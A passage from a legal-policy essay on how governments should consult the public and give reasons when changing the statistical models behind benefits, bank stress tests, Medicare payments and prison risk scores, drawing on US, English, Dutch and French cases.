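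The Court did not say what a "substantive legal standard" is, and lower courts have since disagreed. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, Liu's law review comment on Medicare's scoring of doctors, reviews the cases. In *Select Specialty Hospital-Denver v. Azar* (2019), Medicare had begun refusing to cover certain unpaid patient bills unless hospitals first billed their state's Medicaid program. Some hospitals had not enrolled in Medicaid and some could not, so more than 70 of them stood to lose over $20 million. The court held that the change was substantive, even though it looked like paperwork. A benefits agency that flags more claims for review could face the same argument if some claimants cannot produce the payslips it asks for.

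*Agendia v. Becerra* (2021) reached the opposite result. A regional contractor had refused to pay a laboratory for some genetic tests, relying on its own published policy about which tests were "reasonable and necessary." The appeals court held that the policy needed no public comment because the statute supplied the standard and higher reviewers could ignore the contractor's view of it. The dissenting judge answered that the policy bound the people making the first decision. Agencies will probably defend models by similarly arguing that the score only applies a standard in the statute and that an appeal body can disregard it. The dissent's description is much more accurate for claimants who never appeal.

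### Scholars on algorithms as rules

Danielle Citron argued for treating code as rulemaking in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers who translate a benefits manual into software have to resolve its ambiguities, and they sometimes do so incorrectly. Colorado's benefits system contained hundreds of incorrectly encoded rules, some of which denied people help that the law gave them. Citron argued that programmers were in effect making policy without notice or comment, and proposed that agencies test their systems publicly and let outsiders comment on the design. According to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, technological due process covers both understanding what an automated system does and having a meaningful way to challenge it.

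Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can use machine learning comfortably within existing administrative law. Their *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) added that an agency can adequately justify a model by disclosing its purpose, the data it uses and how well it performs in tests, even if nobody can follow each calculation. This answers the objection that the public cannot usefully comment on a complicated model. People in Arkansas could object to losing their nurses' judgment without seeing the source code, as long as they knew about the change.

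David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho doubted that either advance procedures or later court review would work well for such tools. Their *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) proposes "prospective benchmarking," in which agency staff decide a random sample of cases without the tool and the agency compares the results. An agency could repeat this after every retraining, but could never hold a full round of public comment each time. In Arkansas, benchmarking would have quickly shown how far the algorithm's decisions departed from the nurses'. But a comparison with past practice cannot settle whether the state should award fewer hours, and it would help little where that practice was itself the problem.

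These proposals work best in combination. The public has something to contribute on who should receive care, how much, and which errors the agency would rather make, while whether version 12 performs as well as version 11 is mostly a matter for testing.

### Delay, and consulting once on future changes

The strongest objection to requiring public consultation is that rulemaking is slow. In his lone dissent in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), Justice Breyer cited a government study in which rulemakings took four years on average, and pointed to the tens of thousands of pages of Medicare manuals that might now need public comment. An agency could not retrain a model every year if each change required a four-year rulemaking.

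The Arkansas case suggests a shorter delay. In May 2018, the department planned to publish its proposed rule on June 4. By October 8, about four months after that date, it had a permanent rule and permission to use it. Even so, by October almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their yearly assessment. But the department had already held a comment period in 2015, and adding a few sentences about the algorithm to that notice would have taken almost no extra work.

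Liu makes the best case for exempting some changes from public comment. Medicare scores doctors with formulas called measures, and a low total score for 2022 cut a doctor's payments in 2024 by up to 9 percent. The program used 180 quality measures and 25 cost measures in 2023, and any revision shifts scores and therefore pay. Someone who suggested an improvement in 2022 might wait three years to see it in use, while the old formula kept penalizing doctors for adopting better techniques. Liu would require comment when Medicare first adopts a measure but exempt every later revision for good cause, arguing that the comment stage is unnecessary because the public can already comment elsewhere. For example, a measure of the cost of cataract surgery had eight months of public comment after adoption, and rulemaking would have added only 60 days.

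If rulemaking adds only 60 days of comment, though, other stages must take up most of the three years, and the agency could try shortening those first. The argument also depends on a review process that few government models have. The immigration detention tool, for example, did not go through months of public meetings. An exemption for all later revisions would cover changes that reverse a measure's purpose as well as those that update a billing code. Liu replies that a measure is never really final, so the public can always comment on the next version, but later improvements to the formula do not repay a doctor who loses 9 percent this year.

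A better answer is to consult once on a plan for future changes. The fictional agency could propose a regulation that lets it retrain the model yearly and set the cut-off anywhere between 0.75 and 0.85, as long as each new version passes stated accuracy tests and the flip rate stays under a limit. A change within the plan would apply the regulation rather than amend it, so only changes beyond the plan would need a new round of comment. Under the EU's exception for planned changes, the provider writes the plan, whereas here the public could object that the range was too wide and a court could check whether the agency had answered the objection.

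Medicare already does something like this for its star ratings of private plans. Its regulations list updates the agency can make without a new rule, such as new clinical codes that don't change a measure's target population or purpose, and require public comment for substantive updates. An agency has to draft such a list carefully. Medicare's list lets it narrow the population a measure covers, even though changing who is counted can change the results a great deal, as the hospitals in *Allina* found when Medicare widened a denominator.

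### The English duty to consult fairly

English law has no general equivalent of notice-and-comment. A public body must consult if a statute requires it, if the body has promised to consult or has regularly done so before, or occasionally if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. Any consultation, even a voluntary one, must follow the Gunning principles, which come from a 1985 case about school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account.

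The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). Haringey had consulted residents on a benefits formula that would make many poorer households pay more council tax, a local property tax. The court held the consultation unlawful because it implied that cutting support was the only option, when Haringey could have raised the tax or drawn on its reserves. An English body changing a benefits model may have no duty to consult, but if it does, it may have to describe the realistic alternatives it has rejected. The Arkansas notice would almost certainly have failed the requirement to give enough reasons for an intelligent response, because it did not mention the change.

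## Government models already changed through public comment

Some US agencies already consult the public before changing a model that is in use. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, recently required itself to do this every year for the models it uses to test whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The agency that runs Medicare has done it for years with the formula that sets payments to private insurers, and the Justice Department took outside comments on a tool that scores federal prisoners. The Fed's case is the most useful for understanding the drawbacks, because one of its governors voted against the change and explained why.

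### How a stress test sets a bank's capital

Each year the Fed designs a hypothetical recession, described by 28 variables such as unemployment and house prices, and estimates how much it would shrink each large bank's capital, which absorbs losses. The estimate combines 21 component models, including separate ones for car loans, mortgages and commercial property.

Since 2020 the result has helped set how much capital the bank must hold. Suppose a bank has common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, equal to 13 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily. If the models project that this ratio will fall to a low of 10 percent, the bank needs a buffer of three percentage points plus a year of planned dividends, on top of its ordinary minimum. A new formula for losses on hotel loans can therefore limit how much a bank lends or pays its shareholders.

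### A lawsuit and two new rules

The Fed used to publish the general structure of its models and a list of their key variables, but banks could not use these to work out accurately how a change in their business would affect their results. On December 23, 2024, it promised to consult on significant changes, citing the "evolving legal landscape" (Federal Reserve, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). Banking groups still sued that month. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable," according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

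The banks argue that the models impose binding requirements and so have the force of law. The Bank Policy Institute (2026) and five other associations claim in a joint letter that both the APA and the Constitution's Due Process Clause require the Fed to publish its models and take comments on them. The letter cites *Allina*, the case hospitals won over Medicare's spreadsheet. The court paused the lawsuit because of the Fed's promises, so the banks got most of what they wanted without a ruling on whether the law required it.

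The Fed published its proposal in the fall of 2025 and extended the January comment deadline by a month. Its board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026, according to Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. One rule requires the Fed to consult every year on its recession scenarios and on material model changes. The other sets a bank's buffer using the average of its last two stress test results. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it includes only results from models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially altering their overall level, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*.

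The final rules largely match the proposals, according to 鲍's report on a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. But Bowman credited public comments with two new provisions in the final framework, Campbell (2026) reported shortly before the vote in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*. The Fed also immediately opened another consultation, giving the public 60 days to comment on a better way to model banks' non-interest income.

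### What the Fed publishes

*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo by Fed staff (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), describes what the yearly model documents contain. For each model, the Fed gives the equations, the variables and the coefficients (the numbers that determine how strongly each variable affects the result). It also states the model's assumptions and limitations, gives the reasons for its design, and discusses the alternatives.

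A bank can use the equations and coefficients to run its own loans through the model. Critics who cannot do that can use the discussion of alternatives to argue for an option the Fed rejected, without having to invent one. Haringey council lost in court under the English rules on fair consultation because it had not told the public about the options it had rejected.

The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) summarizes each change from the previous year's models and gives the reason for it. The Fed also posts the proposed and final versions of its scenario data and a review of the comments it received, all listed in its index, *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026*. Readers can compare the two versions of the data to see which numbers changed after the consultation.

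### Twenty basis points

The Federal Reserve's proposal *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines a material change. A model change is "the introduction of a new model or a conceptual change to an existing model." Examples include a different assumption, a new statistical technique, or the addition or removal of a component.

A model change is material if the Fed estimates that it could alter the projected capital ratio of any participating bank by at least 20 basis points, or the ratios of all participating banks by an average of at least 10. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so for a bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, 20 basis points come to $1 billion of capital. If Δ is the change in one bank's ratio and there are n banks, the test is:

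largest |Δ| ≥ 20 basis points, or (sum of all |Δ|) / n ≥ 10 basis points

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts the same as a rise. Suppose a new technique moves five banks by +12, −12, +11, −11 and +9 basis points. No bank reaches 20, and the ordinary average is under 2 because the rises and falls nearly cancel out. But the average size of the changes is 11, so the Fed would have to consult. The flip rate in the benefits example works the same way. To isolate the model's effect, the Fed calculates the changes using the previous year's data and severe scenario.

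The Fed chose 20 basis points because a smaller change would be unlikely to affect a bank's buffer, particularly once the Fed averages two years of results. Without the averaging, it would have considered 10. Its earlier policy called only changes of 50 basis points or more "highly material", so the new threshold is much stricter.

One of two exclusions that weaken the Fed's public comment process is that re-estimating a model on new data does not count as a model change, even if it alters the coefficients. The Fed's reason is that the method stays the same. That is reasonable for a model whose equations are public, but a benefits agency that copied the exclusion could retrain its model every year and never consult anyone about the claimants the model newly flagged.

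The proposal also measures each change separately. Two changes of 15 basis points in the same direction could move a bank's result by 30, but neither would count as material, even if both were in the same component model. The Fed asked the public whether it should add changes together. The Bank Policy Institute wanted it to seek comment on every model change. Adding changes together would be better, since it would cover small changes that have a large combined effect without requiring a consultation on every small fix.

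### The calendar and emergencies

Much of the argument over timing concerned the date of the Fed's snapshot of the banks' balance sheets. The Fed wanted to move it from December 31 to September 30, which would fall before it published the proposed scenarios. The banks wanted to keep December 31 because it matches their annual accounts and budgets, and said an earlier snapshot would be less current and would rely on mid-year estimates of items such as tax and bonuses.

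| Step | Fed's 2025 proposal | Banks' counterproposal |
|---|---|---|
| Balance-sheet snapshot | September 30 | December 31 |
| Proposed scenarios | By October 15, with at least 30 days for comment | By January 5, with at least 15 days for comment |
| Final scenarios | By February 15 | By February 28 |
| Proposed model changes | Before use, if material; no fixed date | By August 31, with 60 days for comment |
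| Final model documents | By May 15 | By February 28 |
| Results | By June 30 | By June 30 |

The banks accepted a 15-day comment period for scenarios to keep their preferred snapshot, though they admitted that the period "would ordinarily be too short." It was workable for them because they expected the published models and scenario guides to make most scenarios predictable. People new to the subject would struggle to respond in that time.

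The Fed sometimes has to adjust a model in the middle of a test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hotel vacancy rates rose above any in the commercial property model's data, and the Fed changed how the model treated them to avoid projecting absurd losses. Under the proposal, it could still make such a change without seeking comment if the effect was below the threshold, as long as it published the change by May 15. For a larger effect, it would have to seek comments first and answer the substantive ones.

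That is stricter than ordinary US rulemaking, which has a good cause exception. The proposal set no minimum comment period for model changes, so the Fed could perhaps hold a very short one. But if a problem appeared in late May, the Fed would have to take comments, respond to them and publish results by June 30, or else use a model it knew was wrong. An agency that copied this design would do better to allow urgent, temporary corrections and take comments while they are in force.

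### Barr's dissent

Governor Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury when the US government first used stress tests in 2009, opposed the reform from the start. In his October 2025 *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr predicted that less conservative models and "gaming by banks" would make the projections too optimistic. Banks would then hold less capital, and the test would provide "illusory comfort." He also warned that the test would ossify, because the Fed would make fewer important changes if it had to consult the public before each one.

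Barr preferred to separate the tests from capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. The Fed could then change its models freely, since a bad result would no longer automatically raise a bank's requirement. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, took a similar view after the final vote, 鲍 reported. Appel considered the tests an increasingly hollow exercise, and wanted the Fed to stop setting capital with them and instead use them to find weaknesses and press banks to fix them. Separating the two would remove much of the incentive to game the models, but the Fed would lose the direct link between a bank's own risks and its capital buffer.

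The banks and the Fed's majority reply that secrecy also does harm, because a bank that cannot predict its requirement may lend less than it safely could. Aiken and colleagues add that academics and analysts can find faults in a published model, and that investors can judge a bank's risks better when they understand its test result. The banks pointed out faults in their own letter, some of them small, such as the same percentage appearing as 0.50 in one place and 50 in another.

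Neither side disputes that banks could adapt to what the Fed publishes. In its proposal, the Fed acknowledges that a bank that knew the scenario in time could rearrange its portfolio to reduce its measured losses without becoming safer. Taking the snapshot before publishing the scenario prevents this but makes the data three months older. For the part of the test that covers trading, the Fed planned to pick a valuation date from a one-year window that closes before it publishes the scenario. Under the final rules, banks with large trading books also face two market shocks a year, and the larger loss counts.

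These precautions do much less about the models themselves, because a bank can study published coefficients for years. It might compare two loans that earn the same interest and make the one with the smaller projected loss. This makes the bank safer, as the Fed would want, if the model ranks the risks correctly, but if it underestimates the risk of one type of loan, many banks may make too many of those loans at once. Aiken and colleagues list related dangers, including a "model monoculture," in which everyone relies on similar models, and delay in correcting a model while risks build up where it is too lenient. Barr is most persuasive here, because disclosure encourages banks to take risks the model underestimates and consultation slows the Fed's response.

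There is little evidence yet on how far banks will do this. According to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026), banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 stress test than in any since 2020, and they then paid out a record amount to shareholders. That fits Barr's prediction, but a gentler scenario or healthier banks could produce the same result. A shift in banks' lending over several years toward the loans the published models treat most leniently would be stronger evidence.

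### A year of frozen buffers

Waiting for public comment can leave requirements out of date. In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). It still ran the 2026 test but did not use the results to update the buffers, as it normally would. Banks therefore kept their old requirements even if they had become riskier or safer.

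Barr (2026) dissented again in February, and in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* called the freeze an example of the stagnation that consultation would cause. That describes 2026 fairly but is weaker as a forecast, because the Fed was disclosing all its models in full for the first time, and even the banks expect fewer changes in most later years. The first round took 21 months from announcement to final rules. An agency that intends to open an old model to public comment should expect a slow first year and decide in advance which version will apply in the meantime.

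### Medicare's yearly notice

Consultation can be quick once it is routine, as it is in Medicare. The program pays private plans a monthly amount for each member, and pays more for members whose illnesses are likely to cost more. A statistical model sets the difference by giving a weight to each group of diagnoses. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, must give notice of proposed changes to the method at least 60 days before it announces the final rates in early April, and must allow at least 30 days for comment. CMS also uses this process for re-estimated weights, which the Fed's definition would exclude.

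On February 1, 2023, CMS proposed a major revision for 2024. The proposal used newer data to estimate the weights, raised the number of diagnosis groups that affect payment from 86 to 115, and cut the number of diagnosis codes that count from 9,797 to 7,770. It dropped conditions such as angina and a form of malnutrition because the people recording them had too much discretion over when to do so. CMS estimated that the new model and a related yearly adjustment would reduce payments by 3.12 percent.

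Insurers objected, and on March 31 CMS adopted the model largely as proposed but phased it in over three years. The new version accounted for a third of each member's risk score in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026. The projected reduction for the first year shrank to 2.16 percent.

CMS took 58 days to consult on a model that directs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That is much shorter than the four-year average for rulemaking that Justice Breyer cited in *Allina*, although CMS had prepared the revision long before the notice. The comments affected the timing much more than the content. Insurers gained time to adjust, but taxpayers paid for two more years of partial reliance on a model that CMS had already decided to replace.

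### The prison tool and its scoring errors

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to assess federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. On July 19, 2019, the department released a tool called PATTERN, which adds up points for factors such as age, criminal record and misconduct in prison. It places people in one of four categories, from minimum to high risk. People in the lowest two can generally use credits from rehabilitation programs to leave prison earlier, so a difference of a few points can affect when someone is released.

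The department invited comments after the release and held listening sessions. Critics warned that several factors would carry racial disparities in policing and sentencing into the scores. In January 2020 the department announced a revised version that no longer counted a person's age at first conviction or whether they had surrendered voluntarily to begin their sentence. Counting voluntary surrender tends to favor people whom a judge has allowed to stay at home until then.

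The consultation did not catch errors in the tool's coding and scoring. A review that the department published in December 2021 found them in the version then in use, and the department moved to a corrected one, version 1.3. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people had ended up in the wrong risk category. The review also found that the tool overestimated the risk of reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian people.

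Commenters could see the tool's factors and points, which was enough to argue about what it should count, and their comments improved the choice of factors. They missed the errors because finding a wrongly coded variable would have required prisoners' individual records, which the department could hardly post online. The reviewers had access to the data and could recalculate the scores. The First Step Act requires the department to review and validate the tool every year.

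### Who can comment

The banks' letter on the Fed's proposal is about 388,000 characters long, roughly the length of a novel. It discusses the models one by one and proposes interim fixes for problems that would take more than a year to solve. Another part of the Fed's proposal would drop a requirement that has each affected bank submit more than 10,000 pages of paperwork on average. US law requires the largest banks to run their own stress tests, so they already employ people who can check the Fed's work. Insurers similarly employ actuaries who can estimate how a new Medicare weight will change their revenue.

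Prisoners have little or no internet access, and depend on civil rights groups and sympathetic researchers to read a technical document and comment in time. Benefit claimants may not know that a model exists, and those in Arkansas had to rely on legal aid lawyers.

This affects what an agency learns from a consultation. Banks point out errors that the Fed's staff missed, but they have the most reason to look for errors that cost them money. In their letter, they ask the Fed to give more credit for hedges and guarantees, which would tend to lower projected losses. The requests may be correct, but nobody with similar resources is looking for places where the models are too lenient. In a benefits consultation, the agency may be the only participant with a modeler, and it could easily mistake a lack of technical objections for agreement.

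If governments extend the practice to models used to judge individuals, publishing equations won't be enough. The fictional city could explain its lower cut-off by stating how many more claims it would flag each year, how long reviews take, and which age groups and types of household would wait longer. It could also show the scores and outcomes of several invented claimants under both versions. A pensioner or an advice worker could then object to the effects without understanding the model. Hearings would help people who are unlikely to write a formal submission. They did in Arkansas, but only after the harm had occurred.

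The city would also need a different threshold. The Fed can require consultation if a change significantly affects any one bank, because it tests only large banks and can calculate the effect on each. With 100,000 claims a year, almost any retraining would change someone's result. The city could instead consult if the flag rate changed by more than a stated amount for any group large enough to analyze reliably.

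Claimants need technical help as well. Many US states fund a consumer advocate to represent households when electric companies ask to raise their rates. A similar office could hire a modeler, examine individual records under a confidentiality agreement and publish its findings before the comment period closed. This would cost money, and the agency seeking comment would need staff too. The Fed's memo lists 33 authors, more people than a city benefits office could spare. A small agency could collect its changes into one yearly notice, as Medicare does, or share an advocate with other agencies.

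## Giving reasons for a change

Most changes to government models never go through public comment, so outsiders often have only the agency's explanation to rely on. In the United States, a judge can strike down a federal agency's policy change if the agency didn't adequately explain it, even if the agency lawfully skipped public comment. The Supreme Court developed this doctrine over four decades in cases that did not involve algorithms.

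### Five Supreme Court cases

In 1981 the US auto safety agency canceled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to comply mostly by installing detachable belts, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate. The agency could have required airbags instead, but it had not discussed that option. An agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to the choice it makes.

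In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an agency changing its position must show that it knows it is doing so and that it has good reasons for the new policy, but need not convince a court that the new policy is better. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated a single fleeting swear word. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore during an awards broadcast, it declared that one word could be enough to break the law and that its earlier rulings to the contrary were "no longer good law." An appeals court had asked for more than the Supreme Court later required, wanting the FCC to show why its old reasons no longer held and why the new policy was at least as good.

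An agency that changes a policy must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations, the Supreme Court majority did not require the FCC to produce data on how swearing harms children, because nobody could run the necessary experiment, but it treated data that an agency can readily obtain differently. A benefits agency can run past claims through the old and new versions of a model, so it could hardly argue that data on the effects of the change are unobtainable.

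The Supreme Court's decision in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) depended largely on car dealers' reliance on an earlier government position. Service advisors, who sell repairs to customers, had sued a dealership for overtime pay. The Labor Department had accepted since 1978 that dealers need not pay them overtime, but in 2011 it issued a regulation reversing that position with almost no explanation. Dealers had negotiated pay around the old position and could have owed back pay, so the Court expected a fuller explanation and refused to defer to the regulation.

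*DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, a program that gave work permits and protection from deportation to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The Department of Homeland Security ended it in September 2017, giving little reason beyond the Attorney General's view that it was illegal. Nine months later, with lawsuits under way, a new secretary added policy reasons. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, disregarded them because the department was defending its old decision rather than making a new one. It then struck down the original decision, partly because the department had ignored how people had relied on DACA when they enrolled in degrees, started careers or bought homes.

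The Court limited the doctrine in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to authorize certain flavored e-cigarettes, and an appeals court accused it of a "surprise switcheroo" because its criteria seemed to differ from its earlier guidance. The justices unanimously disagreed because the guidance was too ambiguous and heavily caveated to support that reading, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*. They also held that a company's belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025). They sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether a separate error was harmless, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food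 and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025).

Together, the cases require an agency to admit that it is changing its policy and to give good reasons that fit the evidence. It must consider obvious alternatives and the people who relied on the old policy, and defend the change in court with the reasons it had when it acted. But *Wages* also gives agencies a reason to be vague. If an agency has never described its model clearly, it has hardly any position to depart from, and claimants will struggle to show that they relied on weights they never saw.

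### An unadmitted change to a payment formula

*Medica Insurance Company v. Becerra* (2023), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, applied these principles to a formula. Medica is an insurer with some members in Medicare and others outside it, and Medicare reimburses it for a share of its costs:

Medicare's share = total cost × (charges for Medicare members / charges for all members)

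Suppose an insurer has $100 million in costs, and Medicare members account for $60 million of its $120 million in charges. Medicare therefore pays half the costs, or $50 million. If officials exclude $2 million of Medicare charges from both charge totals, the ratio becomes 58/118 and the payment falls to about $49.15 million. The formula doesn't change, just as a model's code wouldn't change if an agency changed only the records it counted.

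Something similar happened to Medica. Doctors who treated its Medicare members sometimes billed a Medicare contractor by mistake, and the contractor paid them. Medica included those charges in the ratio for 2006 to 2011 and credited the contractor's payments back to the government. CMS, which runs Medicare, raised no objection in its payment notices of 2013 and 2015. In 2016 it told Medica to leave the charges out, and an auditor then recalculated all six years, cutting Medica's reimbursement by about $6.3 million.

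CMS denied changing anything. It argued that it was applying the formula as written and had not objected earlier because it had not known what insurers were doing. Judge Royce Lamberth called this claim "startling" and said that, if true, it would only confirm that CMS had no earlier policy against the practice. He ruled that CMS had misread its own regulation and had in effect amended it without the public comment that *Allina* requires. He also found the decision arbitrary because CMS had not acknowledged that it was abandoning its practice of not objecting.

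That last finding may be weaker since *Wages*, because an agency's silence is arguably no clearer a position than hedged guidance. The other two grounds do not depend on that finding. Lamberth also did not rule out that excluding the charges could make sense, so CMS could still propose the same policy openly.

### Reasons when nobody chose the weights

CMS officials had decided which charges to count, so a judge could ask them why. When an agency retrains a model, however, software adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit past cases as closely as possible. No official decides that a recent change of address should add 0.03 to a claimant's score. According to a French report on algorithms published by Vie publique, people grow such algorithms more than they write them, and their individual results are very difficult to explain.

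But officials decide to retrain the model, choose what it should predict and from which data, and approve the new version. The agency can give reasons for all of these decisions without explaining the model's weights.

An agency that retrains a system should explain why the old version is no longer good enough. For example, the government may have introduced a new payment that doesn't appear in the old training data, or caseworkers may have noticed more wrongful flags. Under *State Farm*, the agency should also say why it rejected any obvious alternative, such as keeping the old version and correcting one field.

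A government should give separate reasons for its choice of training objective and training data. A model trained to find any error will also flag people who claimed too little, while one trained to find overpayments will mostly not flag them. The fictional city also knows the right answer only for claims that caseworkers have checked, and most of those are claims the old version flagged. If the city trains the new version on these alone, it may miss the same errors the old one missed. Adding a random sample of unflagged claims would help, but caseworkers would have to check them, and some people with correct claims would wait longer for their money. Whether to add the sample is a policy decision that an official can explain.

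Some simple arithmetic shows that the cut-off contains a judgment too. Suppose the score, p, is the true probability that a claim contains an error, and a review always finds the error. Let m be the harm of missing an error and w the harm of delaying a correct claim. Flagging a claim does less expected harm than paying it at once if:

p × m > (1 − p) × w, which is the same as p > w / (w + m)

With a cut-off of 0.80, the city treats a wrongful delay as four times as bad as a missed error. Lowering the cut-off to 0.75 reduces that to three times. Perhaps nobody at the city thought about it this way, but it is reasonable to ask whoever chose the number why delays to claimants now matter less.

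Finally, an agency can give reasons for accepting the new version's measured effects. Before launch, staff can compare the two versions on past claims and see whom the new one flags and clears. If it flags more students, an official who sees the comparison and approves the model has accepted that result, even though no official chose it, and can say why. The Federal Reserve exempts re-estimated models because their method stays the same. That reason applies to the objective but not to the effects, which matter most to claimants. If nobody makes the comparison, the agency has no reasons for the effects and would struggle to show that it had examined the relevant data.

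Software can also rank the factors that most influence a trained model's scores. This ranking is useful if officials see it before they approve the model. If staff first produce it after someone sues, it may accurately describe how the model works, but under *Regents* the agency can't use it as the reason it adopted the model.

### The Dutch and French answers

The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, requires agencies to publish much more than US courts do. Its leading case concerned nitrogen from farms, which damages protected bogs and heaths. A national program allowed new emissions on the assumption that total nitrogen would keep falling, and officials used software called AERIUS to calculate how much each project would add. The program received 4,299 permit applications and 3,103 notifications in its first 18 months, according to the ruling (Raad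 van State, 2017).

An environmental group challenged permits for six farms. The court warned that the system used in the permit decisions could be a "black box" to people outside government, since they could not check how it led to a decision. The court therefore required the responsible ministers to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. The material had to be good enough for objectors, or experts they hired, to dispute it, and for a judge to test the decision.

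The ministers had put 190 factsheets online, but the court still found gaps. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten of them. For example, officials said that assuming 2.5 percent economic growth gave them a safety margin, but they never stated what growth they expected, so nobody could tell how large the margin was. They predicted that nitrogen would keep falling without showing how they had accounted for ammonia in the air, which had stopped falling in 2000. They also exempted very small emissions based on calculations they had not published.

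RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, had taken over managing AERIUS, and its own research found that the software worked correctly. This finding could not answer the court's objection, because software can calculate correctly from an assumption that nobody has justified.

Benhadi traces the disclosure rule to earlier disputes about noise models. In 2015 a minister argued that the coordinates in a road-noise model were too bulky to publish and that objectors could make an appointment to see them. The court said that the minister should attach the data to the noise report, publish them digitally if they were too large to attach, or at least state in the report where people could inspect them. Benhadi adds that programming choices matter as much as inputs. In one case staff had entered a correction that the noise rules did not allow, but the software ignored it, so anyone who read only the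 inputs would have misjudged the result.

The 2017 ruling was about a system's assumptions rather than an update to it. The same reasoning requires a new disclosure for a new version, because retraining replaces the data and sometimes the assumptions. The court also refused to let officials rely on later monitoring to make up for uncertainty at the start. It based this on the precautionary principle in EU nature law, so a benefits agency might have more leeway. In 2019 the court struck down the nitrogen program itself on environmental grounds.

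France's Constitutional Council ruled that a government agency cannot base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the agency's "control and validation" (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018). The Council was reviewing a 2018 law that allowed agencies to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The law's opponents argued that a self-learning algorithm could rewrite its own rules, so the agency would not know which rules it had applied and the public could not read them. The Council upheld the law on the condition that agencies set the rules and criteria in advance and keep control of the algorithm and its later changes, so that they can explain in detail to the person affected how it handled their case.

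Under this ruling, an agency can still retrain a model every month, as long as officials test and approve each version before use. It can't let a model that updates itself without this check decide claims on its own. The Council did not say what validation involves, so an official who signs a form without looking at any results might claim to have validated the model. This would be easier to detect under the Dutch rule, because outsiders could ask to see what the official relied on.

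### Two explanations of the same retraining

Suppose the fictional city's retrained model flags as many claims as before, but more from students and fewer from pensioners. The city could publish this:

> We have updated the model that helps us process claims. This improves accuracy and efficiency, and the number of claims we send for review has not changed. The update is part of our routine maintenance and does not affect anyone's entitlement.

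Or it could publish this:

> On March 2 we replaced version 4 of our claims model with version 5, which selects different claims for review. We trained version 4 on claims from before the rent supplement began, and it has been flagging many pensioners whose claims are correct. We considered exempting those pensioners and keeping version 4, but it would still have missed newer kinds of error. We trained version 5 to predict overpayments above $50, using claims that caseworkers reviewed last year and a random sample of claims that version 4 did not flag. The cut-off stays at 0.75. Before launch, we ran January's claims through both versions, and caseworkers checked every claim on which the versions disagreed. Version 5 flags the same number of claims, but fewer from pensioners and more from students (our change log gives the figures). We accepted this shift because more of version 5's flags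 were correct. Many students need the money before term starts, so we will review their claims within five working days. The head of benefits approved the change on February 20.

If the city were a federal agency, the short explanation would probably fail in court. The city mentions an update but presents it as routine maintenance, much as CMS in *Medica* insisted that it was only applying an existing formula. The explanation would not fail just for being short, because under *Fox* a judge should uphold an unclear explanation if the agency's path "may reasonably be discerned." But here a judge could not tell why the city retrained the model or what it means by accuracy. The sentence about the number of claims is true, but it hides the most important effect. If a student sued, the city could not cite the rent supplement as a reason for the first time in court, unless records from before the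 launch showed that it had been one.

In the longer explanation, the city admits the change, gives evidence and considers an alternative. It also addresses the conflict between the new data and its earlier findings about pensioners, as *Fox* specifically requires. The city doesn't have to prove that version 5 is better in every respect. Students could hardly claim to have relied on version 4's unpublished weights, but they may have counted on prompt payment, which the five-day promise addresses.

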